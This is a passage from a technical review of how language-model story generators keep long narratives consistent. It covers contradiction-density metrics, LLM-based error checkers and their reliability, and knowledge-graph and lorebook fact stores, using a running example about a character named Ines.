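The comparison does not fully support this inference, because whole stories are full of easily predicted words, whereas a contradiction usually involves a name, number, date or colour. Such words can be hard to predict even when correct. The first time a story mentions Dorian's eyes, blue, green and brown may all be likely, and none would be an error. A fairer test would compare contradictions with passages in which the model correctly repeats a fact of the same kind. If the contradictions still had higher entropy, uncertainty would be a sign of error, but if the two were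 equal, high entropy would only indicate that the sentence contains a specific detail.

Even a real difference in uncertainty might be a poor warning sign, because contradictions are so rare. Stories by Qwen3-4B averaged about 4,900 words, and its CED of 1.685 corresponds to about 0.8 errors per story. At 15 words per sentence, roughly one sentence in 400 contains a contradiction. Suppose a program flagged the most uncertain tenth of all sentences, and these included half of the contradictions. It would have to check about 80 sentences for each contradiction it found.

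### Details that the outline leaves out

A later call may also lack a detail because the model introduced it after the outline was fixed. Wan and Chen's system keeps a list of completed events that the outline does not mention but that may affect the later plot. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the writer, the list averaged 34 entries at the end of a 10,000-word story and 158 at the end of a 100,000-word one. The model selected the entries, so these figures are only a rough guide to how many such details a story contains.

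A fixed outline can also conflict with scenes the model has already written. If the model has Tomas throw the key into the river in scene 2, but the outline has Ines use that key to open a box in scene 4, the model must either depart from the outline or contradict scene 2.

In their closest test to an outline-only system, Wan and Chen removed the structured record from their own system but kept the outline and the tools for rereading earlier chapters. In 20,000-word stories, the model then looked back 53 times per story instead of 31, and made 9.4 contradictions per 10,000 words instead of 8.4. The outline evidently lacked some of what the model needed, but the experiment does not show how many of the remaining errors came from those gaps. Because the model could still reread chapters, the results also do not show how many errors a system with only an outline would make.

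### Errors that later scenes build on

Once a system accepts a scene, any error in it becomes part of the story that later scenes have to follow. Suppose an earlier scene puts Ines's scar on her left hand, but scene 4 puts it on her right. The model then writes a scene 5 where a doctor examines the scar on her right hand. Two passages now place the scar on the right hand, and only one places it on the left.

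This follows naturally from how a model generates text, but there is little direct evidence of how often it happens. Li and colleagues found that different types of error tend to occur in the same stories, but the correlation is weak and has other possible explanations. A direct test would be to plant an error in an unfinished story, have a model continue both the altered and the original version, and compare the number of later contradictions. No published study seems to have done this.

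The growth of errors with story length offers a limited test of whether contradictions cause further contradictions. Suppose that each one leads, on average, to r more. If r is below 1, the total is 1 / (1 − r) times the number of original errors, so with r = 0.2, every 100 original errors become 125. This factor is the same in any reasonably long story, so error density can stay constant even though some errors cause others. If r were 1 or more, errors would multiply without limit and density would climb steeply as the story went on, but Wan and Chen's measurements show no such climb.

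### Why errors do not grow with the number of pairs

The density of errors should climb steeply as a story grows, even if errors never cause one another, because every new fact could conflict with any earlier one. Since n facts form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, a story with 200 facts has 19,900 possible conflicts, while one with 2,000 facts has 1,999,000, or about a hundred times as many. Wan and Chen reason similarly when they claim that the burden of staying consistent grows faster than the length of the story.

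Their own data can be used to test the argument, because they count only the errors that surface in roughly the last 10,000 words. Suppose a story contains 200 facts per 10,000 words. In a 10,000-word story, all 19,900 pairs of facts could produce an error in that window. In a 100,000-word story, 379,900 pairs include at least one fact from the last 10,000 words, about 19 times as many. If every pair carried the same risk, the longer story would have about 19 times as many errors in the window.

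The actual increase was much smaller. The table gives contradictions per 10,000 words for stories that the two models wrote with a rolling summary.

| Target length | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 words | 9.2 | 6.7 |
| 20,000 words | 10.9 | 9.0 |
| 50,000 words | 11.5 | 9.1 |
| 100,000 words | 11.8 | 9.4 |

Density rose by a factor of 1.3 for DeepSeek and 1.4 for GPT-5.6 Luna, mostly between 10,000 and 20,000 words.

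The pair argument fails mainly because most pairs of facts cannot conflict. The position of Ines's scar, for example, cannot contradict the length of the voyage. If each fact could conflict with only five others on average, a story with 200 facts would have 500 risky pairs and one with 2,000 facts would have 5,000. The risk would then grow in proportion to length.

A model also has to mention an old fact to contradict it, and a scene of a given length has room for only so many such mentions. If each mention is equally likely to be wrong, the total number of errors grows in proportion to the number of scenes. The small increase in error density may mean that mentions become slightly more likely to be wrong as a story gets longer, or that a 10,000-word story has fewer errors for its length because its opening has little to contradict. The judge may also miss more errors in very long stories,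 although the fixed window is meant to limit this.

A program that checks a novel by comparing every fact with every other could have to make two million comparisons, so it needs a way to find the few pairs that concern the same person or object.

### What a fact store could remedy

A fact store can help when a model overlooks facts in a long input, because the system can place the relevant entries right before the request for the next scene. Zhang and colleagues tested something similar by adding a second copy of the mathematics problem at the end of the input. At 8,000 tokens, all nine models then scored within four points of their accuracy when the problem appeared only at the end. A second copy in the middle was less reliable, raising Kimi k2.5 from 40% to 92% but leaving Qwen 2.5-7B at 4%. At 64,000 tokens, two of the four models tested were still 10 and 12 points short of their end-only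 accuracy, even with a second copy at the end. The experiment repeated a question rather than a fact, so the benefit for stories may differ.

When a fact changes during a story, a store can leave out the old values and supply just the current one. But if the system also includes the full text of the earlier scenes, the old values are still in the input and may interfere. Wang and Sun's results suggest that telling the model to ignore them would not be enough. Leaving out the earlier scenes avoids this interference but makes the system depend more on the store being complete.

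A fact store is most clearly useful for details that the model would otherwise invent again. If the system records the scar after scene 1 and retrieves the entry for scene 4, the model doesn't have to make up which hand it is on. But the extraction program may not record a detail as minor as a scar, or the search may not return it for a scene about a porter in New York.

No entry in a fact store would prevent certain errors, including sudden changes of tone, events without an adequate cause, and breaches of unstated rules, such as Ines's train journey.

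A fact store can make an accepted error harder to correct. If the model puts the scar on the right hand in scene 4, the extraction program may replace the correct entry with the wrong one. The system would then give the model the error as an established fact for every later scene, and nothing in the store would contradict it. To prevent this, the system has to compare each new scene with the store and recognise any contradiction before updating the store.

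## Detecting and counting contradictions

Writing systems usually rely on a language model to recognise contradictions between a new scene and the fact store, and ConStory-Bench also uses one to detect contradictions. Such a checker can miss an error or report one that isn't there. Both mistakes distort a benchmark's scores. In a writing system, a missed error enters the store as an established fact, while a false alarm makes the system rewrite a sound scene, perhaps removing a lie or a clue that the plot depends on.

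### Errors planted in fairy tales

Measuring a checker's accuracy requires stories whose errors are already known. Ahuja and colleagues built the FlawedFictions collection of such stories from old fairy tales, myths and legends. To create a continuity error, their method establishes a fact early in the story and then continues as if it were false.

A language model first divides a story into three acts and lists the facts that the first act establishes. It rates how much each fact matters to the later acts, and the program keeps only the moderately important ones, because reversing a trivial fact would change nothing and reversing a central one would make the story incoherent. The model then rewrites the whole story with one of the kept facts reversed, and the program joins the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts. In the Ines story, the first act would keep the scar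 on her left hand, and the later acts would come from a version in which it had always been on her right.

The rewritten acts were sometimes still compatible with the original fact, so a model examined the altered lines of each story five times. The program discarded the story unless the model found a contradiction at least four times. At least three people then judged each remaining story, and a majority had to agree that the error was real. About 70% of some 300 stories passed. The finished test mixes 207 flawed stories with 207 unaltered ones, and the stories average 731 words.

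A checker has to decide whether each story contains an error. For the stricter location score, it must also quote at least one sentence that contains the error and one that the error contradicts. A checker that always answers "no error" scores about 0.50 on both measures, because half the stories contain no error. A second collection of 200 fairy tales, averaging 2,703 words, tests the effect of length.

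| Checker | Short stories: accuracy | Short: location score | Long stories: accuracy | Long: location score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English undergraduates | 0.76 | 0.68 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a second model verifying | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| o1, medium effort | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
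| Always "no error" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

On short stories, the best model matched the nine students, although they read only 50 of the stories. The students raised fewer false alarms than the best models but missed more errors. On long stories, even o1 barely beat the checker that never reports an error.

More reasoning rarely helped. On short stories, o3-mini's location score fell from 0.52 at low effort to 0.47 at high effort, although it generated more than five times as much reasoning at high effort. To score 0.07 on the long stories, it must have reported errors in more than four fifths of the long stories that had none.

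The number of sentence pairs, like the number of fact pairs, grows much faster than the length of the story. At 15 words per sentence, a 731-word story has about 1,200 pairs to compare, and a 2,703-word story has about 16,000.

Comparing sentences without their context does not work either. A program that compared every pair of sentences this way had a location score of 0.04 on the short stories. "The key is in the drawer" and "the key is in the hollow book" look contradictory without the passage between them, in which Tomas moves the key.

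The models in this test date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. More recently, De Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* that language models are not robust at recognising incoherence in narratives. But in a test by Wan and Chen, described below, a 2026 model did very well on conspicuous errors in much longer texts.

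Ahuja and colleagues also ran their best checker, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with verification, on text written by models. It reported errors in 31% of 200 original fairy tales and in at least 45% of the models' summaries of them. In one tale, a dragon is in a year-long sleep until his brothers wake him, and he then chases a prince. Claude 3.5 Haiku's summary left out the waking, so a sleeping dragon chases the prince. A rolling summary can omit an event in the same way and pass the contradiction on to the next chapter.

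### A thousand planted errors

ConStory-Checker, the procedure behind the ConStory-Bench scores, has four stages. The first is the search by category. In the second, o4-mini compares the suspicious passages in pairs and labels each pair consistent or contradictory. In the third, it records the evidence for each contradiction. The fourth puts these records into a standard format that includes the position of each quotation. The published instructions for the first stage already require both halves of a contradiction, so it is unclear how many false reports the second stage removes.

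To test the procedure, Li and colleagues had Qwen3-235B write 200 stories containing 1,000 deliberate errors, 200 in each category. They measured three quantities:

```
precision = correct reports / all reports
recall    = errors found / errors planted
F1        = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

The checker made 622 reports, and 550 of them matched planted errors, a precision of 0.884. Its recall was 0.550 and its F1 was 0.678. Two professional web novelists who read the same stories found far fewer errors.

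| Category | Recall, ConStory-Checker | Recall, novelists (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Factual detail | 0.625 | 0.068 |
| Characterization | 0.605 | 0.242 |
| Timeline and plot | 0.600 | 0.203 |
| World-building | 0.570 | 0.090 |
| Narrative style | 0.350 | 0.090 |

In their text, Li and colleagues report that the novelists found 171 errors and scored an F1 of 0.281, but their table gives averages of 138.5 errors and 0.229. The figures would agree if those in the text are for the better novelist only. The other novelist would then have found 106 errors and scored about 0.18.

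Li and colleagues conclude that automatic checking is more reliable than human judgment, but the comparison is weak evidence for that. The novelists received one dollar per story and finished all 200 within two days. If the stories averaged only 3,000 words, reading all 600,000 words at 250 words a minute would take 40 hours, not counting the time needed to write down errors. The result shows that o4-mini finds more errors than people who read very quickly, but leaves open how a paid editor with a week and a list of characters would do.

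Li and colleagues do not describe checking that each planted error really was a contradiction, and human readers rejected about 30% of the candidates for FlawedFictions. If the same share of the 1,000 planted errors were invalid and the checker found none of those, its true recall would be 550 out of 700, or 79%, rather than 55%. But errors that a model plants on request may be easier to notice than ones it makes by accident, in which case recall on ordinary stories would be lower than 55%.

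Precision is even harder to generalize to other stories, because it depends on how many errors there are to find, and the test stories have five each. The 72 reports that matched no planted error average 0.36 per story, though some of them probably identified genuine errors that Qwen made unintentionally. On GPT-5's benchmark entries, o4-mini made only 0.09 reports of any kind per story. At that rate, a checker that raised just one false alarm in every twenty stories would be wrong in more than half of its reports.

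The human check of 36 stories for *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* supports the same conclusion. In their final list, the readers confirmed only four of the eight errors reported by the judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and included one that it had missed.

Two readers examined each story. They agreed on seven errors, but only one reader marked each of the other eleven. A coordinator settled on five errors in total, fewer than the readers had agreed on. The paper also reports that, for all three systems compared, the judge's CED on these 36 stories matches its CED on the full sets of 200 stories to three decimals. That would be a remarkable coincidence, so this check deserves caution.

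### Why scores from different studies don't compare

DOME, the system with a knowledge graph, had a CED of 1.033 in the original benchmark. In Wan and Chen's tests, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as its base model, its CED was 9.607, or 16.765 with a different counting method. The range of scores within each study shows that other systems' results also differ between the two.

| Study | Judge | What it counts | Lowest and highest CED |
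|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | o4-mini | Subtypes | 0.113–3.664 |
| *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Subtypes | 0.185–1.350 |
| Wan and Chen, 10,000-word stories | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, changed instructions | Subtypes | 4.541–9.607 |
| Wan and Chen, same stories | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, changed instructions | Instances | 6.392–16.765 |

The released code computes subtype CED, which counts each kind of error at most once per story, while instance CED counts every reported contradiction. In Wan and Chen's 10,000-word stories, instance CED is 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as subtype CED, so the counting rule explains only a small part of the range.

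Neither measure counts distinct mistakes. When Wan and Chen planted single contradictions in stories, the judge assigned each one to about four subtypes on average. They therefore prefer subtype CED as the more conservative measure. Subtype CED removes repeated reports within a subtype, but one mistake assigned to four subtypes still adds four to either count.

The biggest puzzle in the table is that two studies with the same judge and counting rule have ranges that do not overlap. The difference in base models probably accounts for some of the gap, since GPT-5, which wrote the stories in *Shared Worlds, Private Minds*, had the lowest CED in the original benchmark. The mix of prompts does not explain the gap. Wan and Chen used only the open-ended generation task, but in *Shared Worlds, Private Minds*, the generation stories have a lower CED than the average over all four tasks.

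Wan and Chen's appendix suggests that most of the rest comes from their instructions to the judge. Before they changed the instructions, complete 20,000-word stories by an early version of their system had a subtype CED of 1.47, close to the range in *Shared Worlds, Private Minds*. With the new instructions, the finished system had a CED of 5.38 at the same length. The finished system is unlikely to make nearly four times as many errors as the early version.

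The new instructions tell the judge to report only errors that appear after a marker in the text. In 10,000-word stories, the marker comes before the first chapter, so the judge checks the whole story. Wan and Chen ran the judge on 20 stories with and without the marker and checked all the reports by hand. Adding the marker nearly tripled the number of reports, while the proportion that were correct stayed about the same. Of all the real errors found in either run, the judge found 38% without the marker and 91% with it.

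This comparison exaggerates the marker's benefit, because the judge's instructions referred to the marker even when there was none. Dividing Wan and Chen's scores by three would not make them comparable with anyone else's. But the hand check shows that one judge, reading the same stories, can miss most of the errors it is able to find. Some of the low densities in other studies may therefore reflect incomplete lists of errors as well as consistent stories.

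### Judging a whole novel

Wan and Chen's early tests on complete stories showed that a judge's list becomes less complete as the story gets longer. Subtype CED fell by 41% between 20,000 and 50,000 words, and by another 43% between 50,000 and 100,000.

| Story length | Subtype CED | Instance CED |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 words | 1.47 | 1.78 |
| 50,000 words | 0.87 | 1.32 |
| 100,000 words | 0.50 | 0.91 |

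The counting rule exaggerates this fall. A longer story is more likely to repeat a kind of error it already contains, which adds to the word count but not to the number of subtypes. Instance CED, which counts repeated errors, fell by 26% and then 31%.

Wan and Chen's remedy is to judge only about the last 10,000 words, using the same marker. They place it before the last seven or eight of 15 chapters in a 20,000-word story, the last five of 25 at 50,000 words, and the last four of 40 at 100,000. If the doctor in the last chapter examines a scar on Ines's right hand, the judge should report the error even if only chapter 1 says the scar is on her left. The program then divides the number of errors by the length of this final stretch.

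Abandoned plot elements are an exception, because the judge checks the whole story for them. The error count is still divided by about 10,000 words, even though a longer story can contain more of these errors. In stories that Wan and Chen's own system wrote with GPT-5.6 Luna, abandoned elements rose from 15% of all reported errors at 10,000 words to 26% at 100,000.

A shorter final stretch also gets a higher contradiction density, because the judge's list grows more slowly than the text even within 10,000 words. For one set of stories with short chapters, Wan and Chen had to include an eighth chapter to keep the comparison fair. The method also leaves out any contradiction that appears and ends in the first 90,000 words of a long novel, so it measures consistency only in the last part of the book.

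The judge still has to keep track of everything that came before. To test this, Wan and Chen inserted a pair of contradictory statements into each of 120 stories of between 10,000 and 100,000 words. The second statement was always near the end, and the first was just before it, halfway back or in the opening chapter. DeepSeek-V4-Pro found all 120 contradictions, even when the statements were about 101,000 words apart, and put 119 in the intended category. A weaker judge in an earlier trial found 93% of the contradictions in stories of 10,000 and 20,000 words, but only 53% at 50,000 and 100,000.

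These results are much better than o4-mini's 55%, but the task was easier. The statements were explicit and conspicuous, and each pair shared a unique string of text so that a program could check whether the judge had found it. That string may also have helped the judge connect the two passages. The results make it unlikely that the judge simply loses information from early chapters, but they don't show how often it detects subtler contradictions, such as a seven-day voyage that a later chapter says took four days.

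Wan and Chen also inserted 24 pairs of statements that agreed with each other. The judge flagged six of them, or 25%, as contradictions of the kind under test. With so few pairs, the true rate could be between about 12% and 45%. The judge flagged 19 of the 24 as some type of error, most often a shift in style, which is understandable because the inserted sentences did not match the surrounding prose.

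### Lies, dreams and talking horses

Some false alarms come from deliberate features of a story. In FlawedFictions, models treated a character's bluff or feigned kindness as a continuity error, and they flagged magic in fairy tales. They also applied characters' rules too broadly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported a contradiction when a character who refused to try any suit more than once tried on several different suits.

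ConStory-Checker's instructions make such mistakes more likely. Their example of a memory contradiction is a character who claims never to have seen a woman he has spent time with, but in a detective story he may well be lying. Under the instructions for factual details, the judge looks for descriptions that change inconsistently, with no exception for what a liar or an unreliable narrator says. If Tomas tells Ines that the key is still in the drawer, the judge has no instruction to treat his words differently from the narrator's.

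One remedy is to tell the judge what does not count as a contradiction. When Wan and Chen used a judge to train a small model, they told the judge that quoted lies, disputed testimony, dreams, figurative language and established supernatural rules are not contradictions. Their published changes to the benchmark's instructions do not include this list. With such exceptions, a judge could also excuse a real error by deciding that the character must have been lying.

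A general rule for detecting contradictions is difficult to write because what a story allows depends on its genre. Ahuja and colleagues had models retell fairy tales in modern settings, and some retellings kept a horse that talks to its owner. A checker should accept the talking horse in the original tale, but Ahuja and colleagues count it as an error in a modern city where nobody reacts to it.

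A judge has more chances to raise these false alarms in a mystery full of false alibis than in a story where everyone tells the truth. If a fact store helps a model write more convincing liars, the model's CED may rise even though the story remains consistent. A system that rewrites every scene its checker flags could lower its CED by making the characters more honest.

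## A knowledge graph that the user can edit: the pipeline of Pan and colleagues

Checkers miss many errors, so a writing system also needs to prevent them by giving the model the relevant facts before it writes. Pan and colleagues rely on prevention alone. They designed their pipeline, a fixed sequence of calls to a language model, to reduce three kinds of error: wrong geography, objects whose properties change, and characters who behave inconsistently. The system updates a knowledge graph after every scene, and the user can view and edit the graph.

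### From the user's idea to the next scene

The user enters a title, a genre, the protagonists and a short description. A language model turns this into graph entries, one type at a time (characters, then locations and so on). Each entry consists of two nodes, the relation between them and a short description. The Ines story might begin with these:

```
Ines → Lisbon → lives in : She rents rooms near the harbour.
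Ines → Tomas → trusts : They have been friends since school.
```

These are ordinary triples with the relation moved to the end and a note attached. After a first clean-up, which removes duplicates and irrelevant entries, the pipeline goes through the following steps for every scene:

1. A query selects the part of the graph that seems relevant, based on the summary so far and the previous scene. For the first scene, the model gets the whole graph.
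2. The model writes the scene from the selected entries, the summary and the previous scene.
3. The model adds the new scene to the summary.
4. The system extracts new nodes and relations from the scene and adds them to the graph.
5. If editing is on, the user can change the graph, then either have the model rewrite the scene or move on.
6. A clean-up removes entries that are redundant or no longer relevant.

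After scene 1, the update would add entries for the scar on Ines's left hand and the key in the drawer. After scene 2, it would add an entry for the key in the hollow book. But the update only adds entries, so the drawer entry remains until the clean-up or the user removes it. Entries have no validity intervals that could mark the drawer entry as outdated.

The order of the steps causes a problem when the user asks for a rewrite. Suppose the user changes "hollow book" to "flowerpot" and has the model write scene 2 again. In the new version, Tomas also breaks the lock on the drawer. The published algorithm doesn't extract facts from the rewritten scene, so the graph has the flowerpot but not the broken lock. Details from the discarded version can also remain in the graph, and the summary may cover both versions.

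### Why a missing railway does not stop the train

Suppose the graph contains Lisbon and New York but no railway between them. This does not rule out Ines's train journey, because the graph may be incomplete.

Under the open-world assumption, a statement that is absent from a collection of facts may be either true or false. Under the closed-world assumption, it is false. *Machine Knowledge* (2020), a guide to building large collections of facts, illustrates the open-world assumption with Bob Dylan. Even if a collection lists 500 of his songs, a program that uses it must answer "maybe" when asked whether he wrote the national anthem of Vanuatu. *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (2015) compares the two assumptions using a graph with no edge from Leonard Nimoy to *Star Wars*. Under the closed-world assumption, Nimoy was not in the film, while the open-world assumption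 leaves the question undecided.

Neither assumption works for a whole story. If every absent statement were false, Ines would have no mother and no shoes until a scene mentioned them, and the mention would contradict the graph. But leaving a railway out of the graph could never rule out the train if every absent statement were unknown.

*Negative Statements Considered Useful* (2020) describes a compromise called the local closed-world assumption, which treats only certain relations as complete. A story system could treat its list of railway links as complete and its records of families and clothing as possibly incomplete. The prompt would have to include which relations are complete, because the model otherwise receives only a list of entries.

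A simpler solution is to store the rule itself, for example "Lisbon → New York → has no railway to". Storing that the voyage takes seven days by ship would also make a train less likely, since the model would probably use the ship, but it wouldn't exclude a train unless the ship were also listed as the only way to travel.

The query also has to retrieve the entry. The pipeline builds the query from the summary and the previous scene, without a plan for the next one. Scene 3 takes place in Lisbon and is about a missing key, so unless Ines mentions that she is leaving, nothing in the scene points to a transatlantic travel link. Even if the query returns the rule, the model can still contradict it, because the pipeline doesn't check a scene against the graph before accepting it.

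Most models learn in training that no railway crosses the Atlantic, so they will usually avoid the error without a graph. A stored rule is more useful when the story's world differs from the real one, for instance if it has a transatlantic tunnel that closed in 1924. Pan and colleagues do not report testing whether their graph prevents impossible journeys.

### What clean-up can delete

Without the clean-up, the graph would fill with duplicates and outdated entries. But the model has to use the graph, the summary and the latest scene to decide what is still relevant, and none of these shows what later scenes will need. By the end of scene 3, the scar hasn't come up for two scenes, and the summary may not mention it. If the clean-up deletes the entry, the model has to choose again which hand the scar is on when the porter notices it in scene 4.

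If the clean-up keeps the drawer entry, it conflicts with the entry for the hollow book, but deleting it removes the model's record of where Ines will look. An entry for her belief would help, but the pipeline has no step that tracks beliefs, so the extraction model or the user would have to add one.

Removing duplicates can also introduce errors. "The doctor" and "Dr Almeida" may or may not be the same person, and if the clean-up wrongly merges them, one doctor gets the other's history.

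A system could avoid these losses by keeping every entry and using the query to select the relevant ones. The graph would then grow throughout the story, and the query would have to separate current entries from old ones.

### What fifteen readers thought

Pan and colleagues tested the pipeline with 15 people from universities and the creative and technology industries. Each participant supplied a story idea, and the system wrote two five-scene versions, one with the graph and one without. The participants read both without knowing which was which and rated them from 1 ("Not Good") to 5 ("Excellent") for theme, setting, structure, plot, pace, consistency, characters and dialogue. They also rated overall quality.

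The researchers used a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, with simple prompts to make the graph's effect easier to isolate. Their production version used GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

After seeing the results, they divided the stories into two groups. Eight were "kinetic", driven by goals and visible actions, such as heists and quests. Seven were "introspective", driven by memories, inner conflict and relationships. The table gives the average ratings without and with the graph, in that order.

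| Rating | All 15 stories | 8 action-led | 7 introspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 3.73 → 3.53 | 3.50 → 3.63 | 4.00 → 3.43 |
| Characters | 3.13 → 3.53 | 2.38 → 3.75 | 4.00 → 3.29 |
| Pace | 3.27 → 3.27 | 2.88 → 3.75 | 3.71 → 2.71 |
| Average of all eight criteria | 3.49 → 3.51 | 3.13 → 3.73 | 3.91 → 3.25 |
| Overall quality | 3.47 → 3.27 | 3.25 → 3.63 | 3.71 → 2.86 |

Across all the stories, the graph made no significant difference. In the action-led group, the average score on the eight criteria rose by 0.60 (p = 0.039). If the graph had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 4% of the time. In the introspective group, the average fell by 0.66 (p = 0.07).

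These p-values are hard to interpret because the researchers chose the grouping after noticing the pattern. Any set of 15 gains and losses can be divided in many ways, and some divisions will separate most of the gains from most of the losses. Without the graph, the action-led stories also had much lower ratings than the introspective ones, so they had more room to improve. Pan and colleagues call the grouping exploratory and plan to set the criteria in advance next time.

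The largest single gain, for characters in action-led stories, has a p-value of 0.016. But each group has nine ratings, and a common correction for testing nine at once would require a p-value below about 0.0056. With eight participants, the exact form of the study's test cannot give a p-value below 2/2⁸, or 0.0078, even if all eight prefer the graph version, so the study was too small for any single rating to meet the corrected threshold.

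The study also did not count contradictions. Readers rated their overall impression of how consistent the details, events and characters were, and a reader who doesn't notice that a scar has moved from one hand to the other may still give a high rating. In the action-led group, ratings from eight people rose by one point in total, while over all the stories, ratings from fifteen people fell by three points in total. The study therefore provides no good evidence that the graph made stories either more or less consistent. Pan and colleagues suggest that a larger model might do better and that the benefit might be clearer in longer stories, but they tested neither.

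The participants' comments may explain why introspective stories were rated lower. Eleven of the 15 said that the graph added detail, but four of those found the result too literal, bland or less vivid. Four of the seven people with introspective stories called the plot repetitive and rigid. A list of people, places and objects probably makes the model more likely to mention them, which suits a story about a heist better than one about a failing marriage.

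### Changing the story through its graph

In the second part of the study, 14 of the participants edited the graph while the model wrote a new story. One added traps, cut the power and encrypted the doors. Another turned a battle into a birthday party. Eleven rated their sense of control "Very Good" or "Excellent", and 13 said they would prefer to use the editor.

Participants were asked how much more in control they felt when they could edit the graph, which assumes that editing made them feel more in control. They also had no other editing method to compare graph editing with, such as changing an outline or the text itself.

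Seven of the 14 reported that some edits disrupted the story or were not reflected accurately in it. Concrete changes worked best. When someone tried to create a vague sense of being watched, the model tended to introduce an actual watcher or state the feeling outright. It turned hidden resentment into open dialogue, and attempts to make a character's memory unreliable did not carry over to later scenes.

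An editor helps consistency mainly by letting the user correct a wrong entry before it affects the next scene. If the extraction model records the scar on the wrong hand, Ines's author can fix it in a few seconds. But an edit can also cause a contradiction, because the system rewrites only the current scene. If the author moves the scar to the right hand after scene 3, scene 1 still places it on the left, and the graph will lead the model to contradict scene 1.

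### Recurring characters, lost items and plot twists

*Remember Me*, a paper by Tan, Campanell and colleagues for the 2026 International Conference on Computational Creativity, describes a similar pipeline without a user. A "writer" produces a chapter of 800 to 1,200 words, a "grapher" extracts its entities and relations, and a "planner" starts the next round. The grapher receives a list of existing entities and must reuse their names, which helps prevent duplicates. The writer receives up to three recent chapters and every character and character relationship recorded so far, so it doesn't need a search to retrieve a minor character from chapter 1.

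Pan and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to write 50 stories with the knowledge graph and 50 with ordinary prompting, then measured how often characters and relationships reappeared.

| Average per chapter | With graph | Without graph |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter 1 characters still present | 68.9% | 62.2% |
| Previous chapter's characters still present | 77.0% | 73.1% |
| Chapter 1 relationships still present | 29.4% | 19.5% |
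| New characters | 1.24 | 1.45 |

The first three differences are statistically significant, but the test treats all 501 chapters as independent. Chapters of the same story share a plot and a cast, so the evidence is weaker than it looks from the p-values.

More importantly, a character can return without being consistent. If Ines appeared in every chapter with the scar on a different hand, she would still count as fully retained. The score also falls when a character dies in chapter 1 and correctly stays dead. Pan and colleagues do describe a contradiction in a story written without the graph, in which a man too frightened to act turns out, one chapter later, to have been working with an undercover Interpol agent. But this example comes from a comparison of only two stories.

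*SCORE* (Yi, He and colleagues, 2025) tracks objects and mainly evaluates existing stories. It marks each important item as active, lost or destroyed. If a lost or destroyed item reappears without explanation, it reports an error and keeps the old status. In one example, a girl called Wakana fidgets with a hairpin she lost in an earlier episode. GPT-4o reported the error when given SCORE's records, but reported no major continuity errors without them.

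Three states are too few for the Ines story, because the key counts as "active" both in the drawer and in the hollow book. The formal version of the rules also makes "lost" permanent, so a program that applied them strictly would reject a scene in which Ines finds a lost key.

With SCORE, the consistency of the seven models' evaluations rose by 1.9 to 7.8 percentage points. Their scores for item status rose from zero to between 76% and 98%, but every model probably started at exactly zero because the basic prompt did not ask about items. The abstract reports 23.6% higher coherence and 41.8% fewer hallucinations, but the results tables show coherence gains of at most 7.7 points and include no measure of hallucinations.

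Yi and colleagues also removed one component at a time. Consistency fell from 89.7% to 72.1% without item tracking. This suggests that tracking matters a great deal, but the comparison is hard to trust because six of the seven models had scored higher than 72.1% without any part of SCORE.

A graph can also help a system invent new events. The system in *Long Story Generation via Knowledge Graph and Literary Theory* (Shi, Huang and Feng, 2025) compares the two most recent sections of the outline. If they are too similar, it builds a graph around the main character's current goal and adds an obstacle connected to that goal. If Ines's goal is to fetch the key, the new node might be a landlord who has changed the locks. The model then writes the next section of the outline from the enlarged graph.

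To test this step, they had GPT-3.5-turbo choose between stories written with and without it, using 30 pairs per genre. It chose the version with twists in 18 of the science fiction pairs, 15 of the romance pairs and 24 of the fantasy pairs. Only the fantasy result is clearly better than chance. The model chose the better story overall, so the test does not show how twists affect consistency, though each new obstacle adds a fact that later scenes can contradict.

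### Lore entries in commercial writing tools

Several commercial tools let users write their own fact store as short notes about characters, places and rules. These notes are usually plain text instead of triples, and the program finds them by matching words. NovelAI's *Lorebook* describes a writing service in which each entry has one or more activation keys. When a key appears in the recent story, the program inserts the entry into the model's input. It searches at most the last 10,000 characters, or somewhat under 2,000 words.

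This method works well for a fact like Ines's scar. If her entry says that the scar is on her left hand and the entry's key is "Ines", the model receives that fact whenever a recent passage names her, even if the scar was last mentioned fifty scenes ago.

It works less well for the train. If the author writes an entry saying that no railway crosses the Atlantic and chooses "train" as the key, the program won't insert the rule until the word has appeared, and by then Ines may already be on board. "New York" would be a better key if the city is mentioned before she leaves. The author can also set the entry to "Always On", but every permanent entry takes up space in the context window.

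AI Dungeon's *All About Story Cards* recommends similar notes to help the text-adventure game's model stay consistent, though it gives no measurements. AI Dungeon's *What goes into the Context sent to the AI?* explains that cards get about a quarter of the space left after the instructions, summary and other required text. With a context window of 8,000 tokens and 2,000 tokens of required text, that is about 1,500 tokens. The program searches the last 15 actions for trigger words and ranks the matching cards by how recently and how often their triggers appeared. If the cards don't all fit, it leaves out the lowest-ranked ones.

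Matching by name can also produce false matches. *Codex Tracking*, part of the manual for the novel-writing program Novelcrafter, gives the example of a character called Will, whose entry would match every "will" in the text unless the author turns on case-sensitive matching or excludes certain phrases.

The program can also include related entries, but according to Novelcrafter, it does not send the relation between them. In knowledge graph terms, it sends the nodes without the label on the edge. If an author links Tomas to Ines as her brother, the model may receive both descriptions but not the fact that they are siblings, so the author has to write that in one of the entries.

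Authors can also control when a fact becomes available. Novelcrafter's *Progressions/Additions* gives the example of a character who gets a scar partway through the story. If the scar were in her main entry, the model might mention it too early. The author can instead attach the change to a scene, and the model receives it only for that scene and later ones. The change can add to the main entry or replace part of it. In the Ines story, an author could attach the key's move to scene 2. The model would then be told that the key is in the hollow book when it wrote scene 3, but that it is still in the drawer if the author went back to revise scene 1.

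## Facts that hold for a limited time: Re3 and FactTrack

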